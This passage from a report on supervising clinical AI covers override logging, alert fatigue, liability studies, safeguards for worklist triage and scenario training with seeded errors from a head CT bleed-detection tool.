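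Two studies from other specialties measured whether people were right to disagree with the AI. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnosed 100 images alone, and again three months later with an AI that was right on 95 of them. Their initial diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. Their final diagnosis still differed in 104 of these, and was right in only 31.7% of those cases. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a video study of a condition of the gullet, participants disregarded correct AI guidance in 15.95% of decisions.

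These percentages have different denominators: positive results, disagreements and all decisions. A hospital that wants to compare itself with published figures needs to define its own rate in the same way. It should also expect some users to distrust the AI. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely. About half trusted the tool when it agreed with their first impression, but only two trusted it when it disagreed.

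### Who reviews the log

The AI lead should review the log each month with an emergency physician and someone who can do the statistics. They need to judge only a random sample of the overrides. In the example, 74% of the careful staff's overrides were justified, compared with 21% for the staff who overrode the wrong cases. A sample of 20 from each group would contain about 15 justified overrides for the careful staff and four for the others, which is enough to tell the groups apart.

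An override log does not include the wrong outputs that staff accepted. To find these, reviewers also need to sample cases where staff agreed with the tool and check them against later scans or a second reading.

Clinicians may not notice when a tool gets worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants, over a third of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 heart sounds with an AI. Without telling them, the researchers lowered the AI's accuracy in steps from 90% to zero. Only six participants mentioned the decline unprompted. Even when asked directly about changes in the system, only 37.5% said it had become less reliable. A reviewer who sees a month of results at once is much more likely to notice a decline.

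The reviewers should compare day shifts with night shifts, since *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* reports a relative decline in diagnostic performance at night. They should also look for faults in the set-up. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert that fired whenever physicians opened a patient's medication list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Staff had good reason to dismiss the alert, and the solution was to repair it.

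### What medication alerts show

Prescribing software has warned doctors about allergies, drug interactions and doses for decades. Many of these alerts follow fixed rules and interrupt the prescriber, unlike a mark that AI places on a scan. But they provide far more evidence than clinical AI does about how people respond when software often flags their decisions.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam et al., 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which prescribers overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. The rate was already about 91% in a study with data from late 2000. Depending on the study, reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. Overrides of allergy alerts were mostly appropriate, while the share of appropriate overrides for kidney function alerts ranged from 27% to 87.5%. A high override rate can therefore mean that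 the alerts are poor, that the prescribers are careless, or both.

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from too many alerts, especially irrelevant ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so clinicians miss the alerts that matter. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock et al., 2022) reports that the software at two Saudi hospitals produced 323 alerts per 100 inpatient drug orders. Across inpatients and outpatients, it produced 4.4 million alerts in two and a half years, and prescribers overrode 95.2% of them. Almost 80% of the alerts concerned duplicate drugs.

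Two pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overridden alerts and judged 79.5% of the overrides appropriate. Overrides of allergy alerts were among the least often appropriate, at 62.2% for one type and 43.2% for another. Allergy alerts made up less than 1% of the total, so the dangerous overrides were easy to miss among millions of harmless ones.

The same hospitals asked for a reason at every override. Prescribers chose "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of overrides and "physician approved override" for 43.3%. The second option only restates that a physician overrode the alert. Of the 13,461 typed explanations, 68% were meaningless characters, such as a single letter. Requiring a reason can slow down every prescriber and still produce almost no information.

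More specific codes also have a weakness, because they can record what a doctor plans to do but not whether the doctor does it. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, an American study of interaction alerts, the most common override reason was "will monitor as recommended", at 43.9%. Reviewers nevertheless judged 158 of the 496 overrides inappropriate. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, prescribers overrode 59.6% of alerts about blood pressure in kidney disease, mostly with a promise to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient.

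For the head CT tool, each code should name something that a reviewer can check on the images or in the record:

| Reason code | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|
| Normal structure or calcification | The marked area |
| Movement or another image fault | Image quality and the scanning protocol |
| Known bleed, unchanged | The earlier scan |
| Bleed that the tool missed | The type and size of the bleed |
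| Patient outside the intended purpose | The instructions for use |

The software can detect most overrides by comparing its marks with the signed reports, so the radiologist only needs to select a code. The hospital should require a written sentence only when the disagreement changed treatment.

Stronger alerts change behaviour. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts intercepted 96.91% of the prescriptions they applied to, warnings 54.2% and reminders 0.99%. Interception doesn't prove that the patient benefited, and an incorrect mandatory alert can block good care. A hospital should reserve mandatory alerts for a few dangerous situations and always let clinicians override them in an emergency.

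### Making people look twice

A cognitive forcing function interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think about it. Examples include a diagnostic time-out and a screen that hides the AI's answer until the doctor has entered their own. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that these interventions reduce over-reliance, but that people often find the most effective ones frustrating.

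Results in medicine are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Schlicker and colleagues tested this by having half of their participants classify each heart sound before seeing the AI's answer, with the option to revise afterwards, while the other half saw the AI's answer first. Giving an opinion first did not improve performance overall. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, those who had answered before seeing the AI's answer scored 52.1%, and the others scored 64.6%. Participants had read that the AI was 96% accurate. Their confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI, and those who abandoned their initial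 opinion gained little from having formed it.

*Who Goes First?* (2022), an older imaging experiment, suggests that a forced first reading can both help and hurt accuracy. On the findings where disagreement was least likely, when the AI was wrong, readers who gave a provisional answer first were right in 66% of cases, against 62% for those who saw the AI's answer immediately. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. At face value, a gain of four points and a loss of two mean that the first reading improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. However, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

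If the tool also reorders the list, hiding its mark doesn't make the radiologist's first reading independent. A scan that has moved to the top has probably been marked, so the radiologist knows the AI's opinion before opening it.

Requiring radiologists to read every scan first is therefore hard to justify as a way of catching AI errors, although it may help them keep their skills. Prompting them before they clear a marked scan in a high-risk patient is more promising because it adds work to few cases. The prompt should also make the AI's output easy to check. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. For a head CT, the prompt could show the marked area beside the same area on the patient's last scan.

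### Fear of blame

Staff may also depart from the protocol because they worry about being sued. In an American study by Bernstein, Baird and colleagues (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided against the radiologist:

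| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had also missed the abnormality, it neither helped nor harmed the radiologist significantly. The radiologist looked worse if the AI had found it, but information about the AI's false alarms reduced this effect, especially in the brain bleed case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggested that without this information, people tend to assume AI gets everything right.

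The radiologist was wrong in every version, so the study measures how people judge a bad override, not how often one happens. A jury may judge a radiologist more harshly for wrongly clearing a marked scan than for making the same mistake without the tool. This gives radiologists an incentive to agree with doubtful marks. Agreeing carries less legal risk, but the patient may then have unnecessary scans or treatment.

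In a later study by the same team, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had marked. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered brain damage. Among participants told that the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% of those told that the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. The extra reading may therefore protect a radiologist legally even if it does not improve the diagnosis, so a hospital should not present either benefit as evidence of the other.

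American jurors are a poor guide to European courts. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that German judges usually rely on independent, court-appointed medical experts and that the patient generally has to prove the case. The study therefore asked 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose patient had come to harm after the doctor chose a chemotherapy dose. On a seven-point scale of reasonableness, the physicians gave an average of 6.03 to a doctor who followed AI advice to use the standard dose and 5.31 to one who rejected it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, the ratings did not differ significantly between accepting and rejecting the advice.

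Even the lowest average was well above the middle of the scale, so most of these physicians did not consider it unreasonable to reject AI advice. The results concern a drug dose and may not apply to a missed bleed, but they suggest that a doctor who rejects AI advice that follows standard care should record why.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product. If defective software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 injures a patient, the patient can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that a doctor should have caught the error, though national law may let it recover part of the compensation from others.

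National law, not the directive, determines whether a clinician was negligent in following or overriding an output. The European Commission proposed separate rules for fault-based claims about AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2025 review, describes the division of responsibility between clinicians, hospitals and developers as unclear. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

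This leaves clinicians with an uneven risk. If they follow a wrong output, the patient may also have a claim against the manufacturer. If they override a correct one, any claim is likely to fall on the clinician or the hospital alone, because the software wasn't defective in that case.

A hospital can weaken this incentive but not remove it. It can keep dated records of how often the tool's marks are wrong on the hospital's own patients, which would give a court the kind of information that made the mock jurors less severe. It can also promise not to discipline staff for a reasonable override that proves wrong. It should not promise that the log will stay private, because a court may order its disclosure. *Radiologist burnout* adds that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the archived images, so omitting an override from the log would not hide the disagreement.

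### When the AI acts before anyone looks

The protocol is hardest to apply when nobody sees the tool's output. Suppose an 80-year-old's scan arrives at 2 a.m. with four others ahead of it, and the on-call radiologist takes 12 minutes to read each one. Without the tool, the radiologist would open the scan after 48 minutes. The tool misses a subacute bleed and moves the scan to the bottom of the list. Six more scans arrive over the next hour and go ahead of it, so it waits two hours.

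Nobody can disregard or override this output, because no mark appears and the radiologist hasn't opened the scan. Reason codes and second opinions don't help either. Staff can only reverse the move, and only if a nurse notices that the patient is getting worse or a physician asks why the report is late. If the patient deteriorates slowly, neither may see a reason to check.

The hospital therefore has to build part of the protocol into the list itself, and it can start by preventing the tool from moving any scan down. The lung-clot tool that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied moved positive scans to the top and left the others in their original order. The head CT tool in *Advanced machine learning in action* (Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues, 2018) changed routine scans to urgent if it detected bleeding. This helps, but if three of the six new scans had marks, the 80-year-old's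 scan would still wait 84 minutes instead of 48. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) warns that average waiting times for the targeted disease can also hide delays to patients with other urgent conditions.

A time limit gives further protection. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated the chest X-ray list of a Hamburg hospital, including patients with a collapsed lung:

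| How the list was ordered | Average wait, collapsed lung | Longest wait, collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 minutes | 890 minutes |
| AI, few false alarms | 35.6 minutes | 1,178 minutes |
| AI, few missed cases | 36.7 minutes | 1,293 minutes |
| AI, few false alarms, with a time limit | 38.5 minutes | 979 minutes |

AI more than halved the average wait but made the longest wait longer. Making the AI more sensitive did not solve the problem, probably because more false alarms then went ahead of the few cases it missed. With a time limit, any scan that had waited too long moved to the front of the queue. This removed most of the extra delay in the worst case and added only about three minutes to the average, although the longest wait was still longer than without AI.

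The limit for head CTs would need to be much shorter, and the emergency physicians and radiologists should set it together. The emergency department's screen should show how long each scan has waited, so that a nurse can call before a scan reaches the limit. On a busy night several scans may reach it at once, and reordering the list cannot help if one radiologist has more urgent scans than they can read. The protocol should then require that radiologist to call in a second radiologist.

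## Scenario-based instruction and refreshers

An emergency physician who has read and agrees with the override protocol can still send home a patient with a missed bleed. In scenario-based instruction, trainees work through such a case as it would unfold. At each point, they decide what to do with the information they have, without knowing whether the AI output is right. They discuss their decisions afterwards.

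| Method | What trainees do | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture | Listen and ask questions | Explaining predictive value or the meaning of a mark |
| Product demonstration | Watch or try the controls, often on cases the tool gets right | Learning where marks appear and how to hide them |
| Scenario | Make decisions about a case using scans, screenshots and a telephone | Recognising a wrong output and acting on the protocol |
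| Full simulation | Treat a mannequin in a mock ward, with people playing colleagues | Teamwork and physical tasks |

A scenario needs a room, a screen and someone to run it, but full simulation needs much more. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) used a mock intensive care room with a mannequin, a patient monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. This let them track where doctors looked at the bedside. A hospital doesn't need a mannequin for physicians to practise ringing the radiologist.

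### Why rare failures need practice

In a department that scans 1,000 patients a month, the head CT tool from the earlier example leaves 815 scans unmarked, and five of those show bleeding. If 50 emergency physicians share the patients equally, each physician sees about one missed bleed every ten months, along with about 160 unmarked scans that show no bleed. The physician may not hear about the miss if the patient goes home and later seeks help elsewhere. Staff therefore come to assume from daily work that an unmarked scan is safe.

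Jeremy Wolfe, a professor of ophthalmology and radiology at Harvard, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people reading breast screening images miss a larger share of cases as the disease becomes rarer. The same could well apply to AI errors. If so, staff will notice a larger share of errors in a training session full of them than on the ward.

Palmieri and colleagues distinguish errors that staff can detect at once from those that emerge months or years later. A scenario can reveal either kind within minutes, while trainees still remember why they made their decision.

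The most important part of the exercise is the seeded error, a known wrong output that the trainer includes. Some of these errors can come from the hospital's own test of the tool. In *AI powered learning for smarter radiology education*, the American College of Radiology suggests that institutions collect libraries of AI misinterpretations. It describes a teaching session in which residents review scans that the AI has flagged for bleeding and say whether they agree. This is good practice in judging the AI's flags, but a set of only flagged scans can't teach residents to find bleeds the tool missed.

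### A missed bleed at 1.20 a.m.

The following hypothetical scenario takes about 15 minutes, with another 15 for discussion. An emergency physician, a nurse and a radiologist play their own roles, and a facilitator plays everyone else.

The learning goal differs by role. The physician should keep a high-risk patient until a radiologist has read the scan. The nurse should report a change in the patient whatever the software shows, and the radiologist should find a small bleed on a scan the software has not marked.

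The patient is a 79-year-old man who takes apixaban, a blood thinner, and fell in his bathroom that evening. He has a headache but answers questions normally. His scan shows a thin layer of fresh blood beside a fold of membrane at the back of the brain, and the tool has not marked it. This miss is realistic because the tool that Chavoshi and colleagues tested detected only about three in four small bleeds.

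The facilitator prepares:

- an anonymised scan that the tool really missed, with a bleed that two radiologists have confirmed
- four other scans for the reading list, two of them marked
- screenshots of the list and the emergency department's screen at each stage
- a two-page patient record, with the apixaban on the second page
- a sealed card for the nurse
- two telephones, the override protocol and a scoring sheet.

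The scans open in a training copy of the viewer, so that no practice report ends up in a real patient's record.

The facilitator asks the physician for a written estimate of the chance of bleeding and a plan before showing them the screen. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, then counting both helpful corrections and changes from right to wrong. A physician who planned to wait for the radiologist but discharges the patient after seeing no mark has made a right-to-wrong change.

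| Time | What happens | What the trainees should do |
|---|---|---|
| 01:20 | The scan appears without a mark, third on the reading list | The physician finds the apixaban in the record, treats the scan as unread and tells the nurse which changes to watch for |
| 01:30 | Two marked scans arrive, and this one drops to fifth; the bed manager asks whether the patient can go home | The physician keeps the patient and rings the radiologist about the fall, the headache and the apixaban |
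| 01:45 | The nurse opens the card: the patient has vomited and is answering more slowly | The nurse tells the physician immediately, or rings the radiologist if the physician is busy |
| When someone rings, or at 02:08 | The radiologist opens the scan | The radiologist searches all of it, finds the bleed and telephones the physician |
| After the call | The physician knows about the bleed | The physician withholds the next dose of apixaban and follows the hospital's treatment guideline; the radiologist selects the reason code for a missed bleed |

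At 12 minutes per scan, the radiologist would have reached this patient at 01:44 without the tool. The two marked scans delay that to 02:08. This is still within a one-hour limit, so the limit will not get the scan read sooner and someone has to phone. The facilitator moves the clock from one stage to the next and stops it while the radiologist reads, because the exercise does not test reading speed.

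If the physician discharges the patient at 01:30, the case continues with a phone call from the patient's wife in place of the nurse's card. She says he has vomited and seems slow.

Trainees score two points for an action they take unprompted, one if they take it only after a hint or after the patient gets worse, and none if they never take it.

| Role | Action | Essential? |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | Keeps the patient until a radiologist has read the scan | Yes |
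| Physician | Rings the radiologist before the patient gets worse | No |
| Physician | Mentions the apixaban on the telephone | No |
| Nurse | Reports the change immediately | Yes |
| Nurse | Describes the symptoms without first asking what the AI found | No |
| Radiologist | Finds the bleed | Yes |
| Radiologist | Telephones the result and selects the right code | No |

The three trainees receive separate scores, because a radiologist's good performance could hide a physician's mistake in a shared score. Anyone who scores zero on an essential action practises again with a similar case, whatever their total score.

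### The debrief

A written script helps the facilitator cover the same ground with every group. Two sets of resuscitation guidelines recommend scripts for this purpose, the American Heart Association's *Part 12* (2025) and Nabecker, de Raad and colleagues (2025), in *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 Education for Resuscitation*. For this case, the questions could be:

- How likely did you think a bleed was before you saw the screen, and how likely afterwards?
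- What did you take the missing mark to mean?
- What did you look at next?
- When did you learn about the apixaban?
- What made it easy or hard to ring the radiologist?
- What would you have done if nobody had answered?
- How often does our tool miss a bleed like this?

The question about where people looked comes from a weakness that Festor and colleagues observed. Doctors looked at the AI's advice 37% more often when it was unsafe, but did not check the chart or the patient monitor any more often. They seem to have noticed something odd without going back to the evidence that could explain it.

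The facilitator should answer the last question with a figure, and it is better to say that the tool misses one small bleed in four than that it finds three in four. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, had 175 students diagnose a fictitious disease with help from an AI. Students who had read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its bad advice less than those who had read that it was right 80% of the time.

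This scenario leaves out the radiographer because it begins with a finished scan. The thyroid review describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 people scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe. CT depends less on the operator's manual skill, but a radiographer could practise with a version in which the patient moves during the scan and the tool returns an unreliable result.

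### Cases where the tool is right

If every scenario contained an AI error, trainees could pass by ignoring the tool. The missed bleed therefore belongs in a set of four cases, two with a wrong output and two with a right one:

| Output | What the scan shows | What tempts the trainee | Good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | A thin bleed in the man on apixaban | Sending him home | Keep him and ring the radiologist |
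| Mark on the falx | A small but real bleed | Dismissing a familiar false alarm | Look again and ask a colleague before clearing the scan |
| No mark | No bleed in a confused patient with a severe infection | Insisting on a bleed after the radiologist has found none | Accept the reading and treat the infection |
| Mark on the falx | Normal membrane | Ordering another scan because the AI marked this one | Compare it with an earlier scan, clear it and select a code |

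The real bleed on the falx is the hardest of these cases for well-trained staff. The patient is a 34-year-old who fell off her bike, feels well and wants to go home. The tool has marked her falx, and the radiologist has learned that many of its false marks fall on this membrane. That knowledge helps with the normal scan but is misleading here, so the radiologist can only tell the two cases apart by looking carefully at the images. The protocol's rule about asking a colleague also applies, because the patient is about to leave.

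The AI is wrong on two of the four scans, so a radiologist who accepts every output or rejects every output gets only two right. If the hospital scored only the scans with planted errors, rejecting every output would earn full marks. An emergency physician could still do well by demanding an urgent reading for every patient, so the programme also needs a low-risk patient whose scan can safely wait.

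The session should open with a case in which the tool is right. Festor and colleagues did this to establish some trust in the AI. Vicente and Matute cite research in which people who saw an AI fail at the start followed its advice less afterwards, and such people may become too reluctant to use it. In later sessions the facilitator should vary the number of errors, or trainees will count them.

Writing new cases doesn't have to take long. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, the study of 20 radiology residents, used synthetic patient histories reviewed by specialists, and argues that language models make such cases affordable. However, the residents read descriptions of findings instead of images. A hospital can have a language model draft the cyclist's history if a clinician checks it, but the radiologist still needs a real scan to read.

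### Being told about failures and meeting them

Warning staff that an AI tool can fail may cost less than training them with scenarios. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared the two approaches in engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. All the students learned that the aid could fail. During training, one group also experienced the aid failing to raise an alarm for two of ten faults.

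The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, so everyone had time to become less vigilant.

| What the aid did wrong | Students who erred after a warning only | Students who erred after practising with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm for the tenth fault | 80% | 18% |
| No alarm for the 13th fault | 22% | 18% |
| Wrong diagnosis of the 14th fault | About 74% | About 74% |

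Practice with missed alarms greatly reduced errors of omission at the first missed alarm. By the next one the other group had almost caught up, presumably because they had learned from a real failure what they had not learned from the warning. But the practice did not reduce errors of commission, and about three-quarters of both groups ordered the wrong repair. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which practising with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them more watchful when the aid raised no alarm.

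A silent alarm resembles an unmarked bleed, and a wrong diagnosis resembles a false mark on the falx, so the result is a good reason to include both kinds of error in training. But it is weak evidence of how much a hospital would gain, because only 23 students provided usable data, none of them had clinical training, and they took the test on the day they practised.

A fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had looked at all the information needed to see that it was wrong. Debriefs should therefore cover how trainees interpreted the evidence as well as whether they looked at it.

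The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts as well as beginners. The spacecraft experiment is compatible with this, since 18% of the students who had practised still missed the silent fault. Training can reduce one kind of error without preventing the bias. In another of Vicente and Matute's experiments, a warning about AI errors gave people some protection, but those with AI support still made more mistakes than people who worked without it.

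### Evidence from clinicians

A more recent trial comes much closer to the task in the scenario, although it involved no AI. In *Error Management Training and Adaptive Expertise in Learning Computed Tomography Interpretation* (Aliaga, Bavolek and colleagues, 2024), emergency medicine residents in the United States took an hour-long online course on reading head CTs. All studied the same nine scans and explanations. One group had to answer hard questions before seeing the explanations, such as where a bleed was and what type it was. A second group answered easy questions first, and a third went straight to the explanations.

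| Group | Errors during training | Score on familiar kinds of case | Score on new kinds of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions first | 51.4% | 75.1% | 60.6% |
| Easy questions first | 15.8% | 73.6% | 45.2% |
| Explanations only | Not applicable | 74.4% | 40.9% |

The hard questions made no difference to performance on familiar cases but improved it considerably on new ones. First-year residents who were given the hard questions made the most mistakes in training and then scored highest on the new cases. This supports letting trainees commit to an answer, even a wrong one, before anyone explains the case.

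Residents took the test immediately after the course, so the trial doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. Only 64% of the residents given hard questions completed the test, compared with 80% of those given explanations only. If the hard questions led weaker residents to drop out, the gain would look larger than it was, though the residents who stayed had similar backgrounds in all three groups. For clinical AI, the trial suggests how to teach people to read the scan, but it can't show whether they would trust their reading when the software disagreed.

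Simulation in general has much more evidence. *Technology-enhanced simulation for healthcare professionals* (Mitchell and Ivimey-Cook, 2023) pooled 59 randomised trials that compared simulation with traditional teaching on the same topic. The average trainee in the simulation groups did better than 79% of those taught traditionally. Training over several days had a larger average effect than training on a single day.

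Three details limit how far these results apply to the head CT scenario. Most of the trials involved people still in training, and the estimate for practising physicians was too imprecise to rule out the possibility of no benefit. All the trials tested participants immediately after the training. The analysis also excluded simple, low-technology simulations, so it provides little evidence about an exercise with three people in a room and a telephone. Computerised patient cases are the closest match, and their results were very good, but they came from few and relatively weak studies.

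Festor and colleagues had 38 intensive care doctors each assess six simulated patients with sepsis. The doctors received advice for each patient, supposedly from an AI, on doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The advice was safe for four patients and deliberately unsafe for two. The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. This rises to 92% when requests for a senior opinion are included.

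The doctors would also have stopped 29% of the safe doses. Some may have preferred another reasonable dose, but the figure shows why a test needs to include correct outputs too. When the nurse used a prepared script to try to talk doctors out of their decision, they changed the dose only 5% of the time.

These results are encouraging, but the unsafe doses were extreme by design and the doctors were not rushed. When an AI misses a bleed, its output contains nothing alarming for the physician to reject. The experiment tested doctors without training them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the two ChatGPT trials described earlier, also used seeded errors only to test doctors. None of the three studies compared practice on seeded errors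 with another way of teaching.

Experts nevertheless recommend the method. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, suggests simulations with intentionally wrong AI advice, and a pause to think when the advice conflicts with the patient's condition. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Education* proposes giving radiography learners a deliberately misconfigured AI system whose faults they must detect, investigate and correct. This exercise would suit the IT staff and radiographers who may have to stop the head CT tool. Both are only proposals, so a hospital that adopts either should measure whether it works.

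### How quickly the skill fades

Skill decay is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. The best-known evidence in healthcare comes from cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which staff learn on mannequins and may rarely perform. The American Heart Association reports that CPR skills often decline within three months of training, but traditional programmes repeat it only every one or two years.

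Short, frequent sessions help. In one trial cited by the association, nurses practised CPR at different intervals, and the monthly group had the highest share with excellent CPR after a year. Other trials used sessions of 15 minutes every two, three or six months, or 30 minutes after one, three and six months. But in one study, attendance fell as sessions became more frequent.

*Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education* (Lee, 2026) reviewed 20 studies and likewise found that people generally retained more from spaced sessions than from a single one. Many of the studies had a moderate risk of bias or raised some concerns, but two trials with nursing students that favoured spaced or personalised schedules were among the most reliable.

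The same refresher interval may not suit everyone. *Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation (CPR) Competency Retention Among Registered Nurses in Critical Care* compared critical care nurses with nurses on general wards. Knowledge scores differed significantly between reassessment times on general wards but not in critical care, where nurses are likely to use CPR more often. The study could not track decline in individual nurses, so it only weakly suggests that people who use a skill at work need fewer refreshers.

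CPR is an imperfect analogy for supervising AI. Chest compressions are a physical skill with a known correct depth, and a training device can report every mistake immediately. Spotting a missed bleed takes judgement, and the correct answer may emerge days later or never. CPR technique also changes little for years, while the head CT tool can change overnight.

The AI skill could also fade faster than CPR skill. A nurse who performs no CPR for six months only goes without practice, but a physician who sees a hundred unmarked scans without a bleed in that time gets practice in trusting the tool. However, a radiologist reads scans every day and is unlikely to forget how. The CPR evidence supports short, repeated sessions, but it doesn't show whether three months is the right interval for AI training.

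### Fixed intervals and triggers

The AI Act sets no interval for refreshers. Interface proposes reviewing the overseers of high-risk systems at least yearly, which is a reasonable minimum but is not based on measurements of skill decay.

A hospital could start with one ten-minute case every three months, perhaps at a shift handover when staff are already together. For 50 physicians, this takes about 33 hours of their time a year. To test whether less frequent training is enough, the hospital could randomly assign half the physicians to a case every six months instead. If both groups then do equally well on the same new cases, the longer interval is probably enough. If each physician is tested on only a few cases, a small difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

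Fixed intervals deal with gradual forgetting but can leave staff with outdated knowledge for weeks. Certain events should therefore trigger a refresher at once:

| Trigger | Who needs the refresher | What they practise |
|---|---|---|
| An update that changes the results | Everyone who sees the marks | Scans on which the old and new versions disagree |
| A new threshold | Everyone who sees the marks | Scans that have gained or lost a mark, with the new error rates |
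| An incident | Every group involved | An anonymised version of the case, and a similar one in which the tool was right |
| A long spell without errors | Staff who have met no wrong output | A missed bleed and a false mark |
| Long leave or a move to another department | The person concerned | The local rules and how common bleeding is there |

A training case used after an incident should be paired with one in which the tool was right, because staff may otherwise overreact. A department that has just sent home a patient with a bleed the tool missed will readily distrust the tool, and may start dismissing its correct marks as well.

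A long spell without errors is the least obvious trigger for a refresher, because it looks like good news. Three months without a missed bleed is normal for an individual physician and means it's time to practise, but it would be suspicious for the whole department. If the tool misses an average of five bleeds a month and the misses occur at random, the chance of a month with none is less than 1%. Staff have more likely stopped finding or recording the misses, so the AI lead should check a sample of unmarked scans before crediting the tool.

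### Confidence, knowledge and performance

*Simulation*, an article on simulation in medical education, describes four levels of competence proposed by Miller: "Knows, Knows How, Shows How, and Does". A physician knows that a missing mark isn't an all-clear, knows how to apply this to a patient on blood thinners, shows it in a scenario, and finally does it on a night shift. Common tests reach different levels:

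| Test | Example for the head CT tool | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated scale | "I can tell when the tool is wrong", from 1 to 5 | Confidence | Staff can be confidently mistaken |
| Quiz | "What does a missing mark mean?" | Knowledge, and sometimes how to apply it | Staff may know the answer but not act on it |
| Observed scenario | The man on apixaban | Performance under observation | A session contains few cases, and people behave differently when watched |
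| Review of real cases | Reports on scans where the tool was wrong | Performance at work | Errors are rare, and the truth may take time to emerge |

Self-rated scales cost the least to run and give the weakest evidence, but they help find staff who are afraid of the tool, or who are confident but do badly in scenarios. A quiz can quickly show that half a department thinks an unmarked scan has been cleared, but only the last two tests can show whether anyone rings the radiologist.

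Combining these tests makes sense because each can explain the others' results. If physicians do well in the quiz but discharge the man on apixaban, they don't need another lecture. The hospital should ask why they discharged him, since the reason may be pressure from the bed manager.

### Three errors out of four

If a radiologist attends two full sessions and catches three of the four seeded errors, the observed success rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 99%. The radiologist could be excellent or could miss most errors. A single session, with only two seeded errors, provides even less information.

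A pass mark doesn't solve the problem. If the hospital requires staff to catch three out of four seeded errors, someone who catches only half of all errors will still pass 31% of the time, while someone who catches 90% will fail about 5% of the time. To show with reasonable confidence that a person catches more than 80%, the hospital would need them to catch 14 seeded errors in a row. That would take seven two-hour sessions, and even a radiologist who catches 95% of errors would have only about an even chance of catching all 14.

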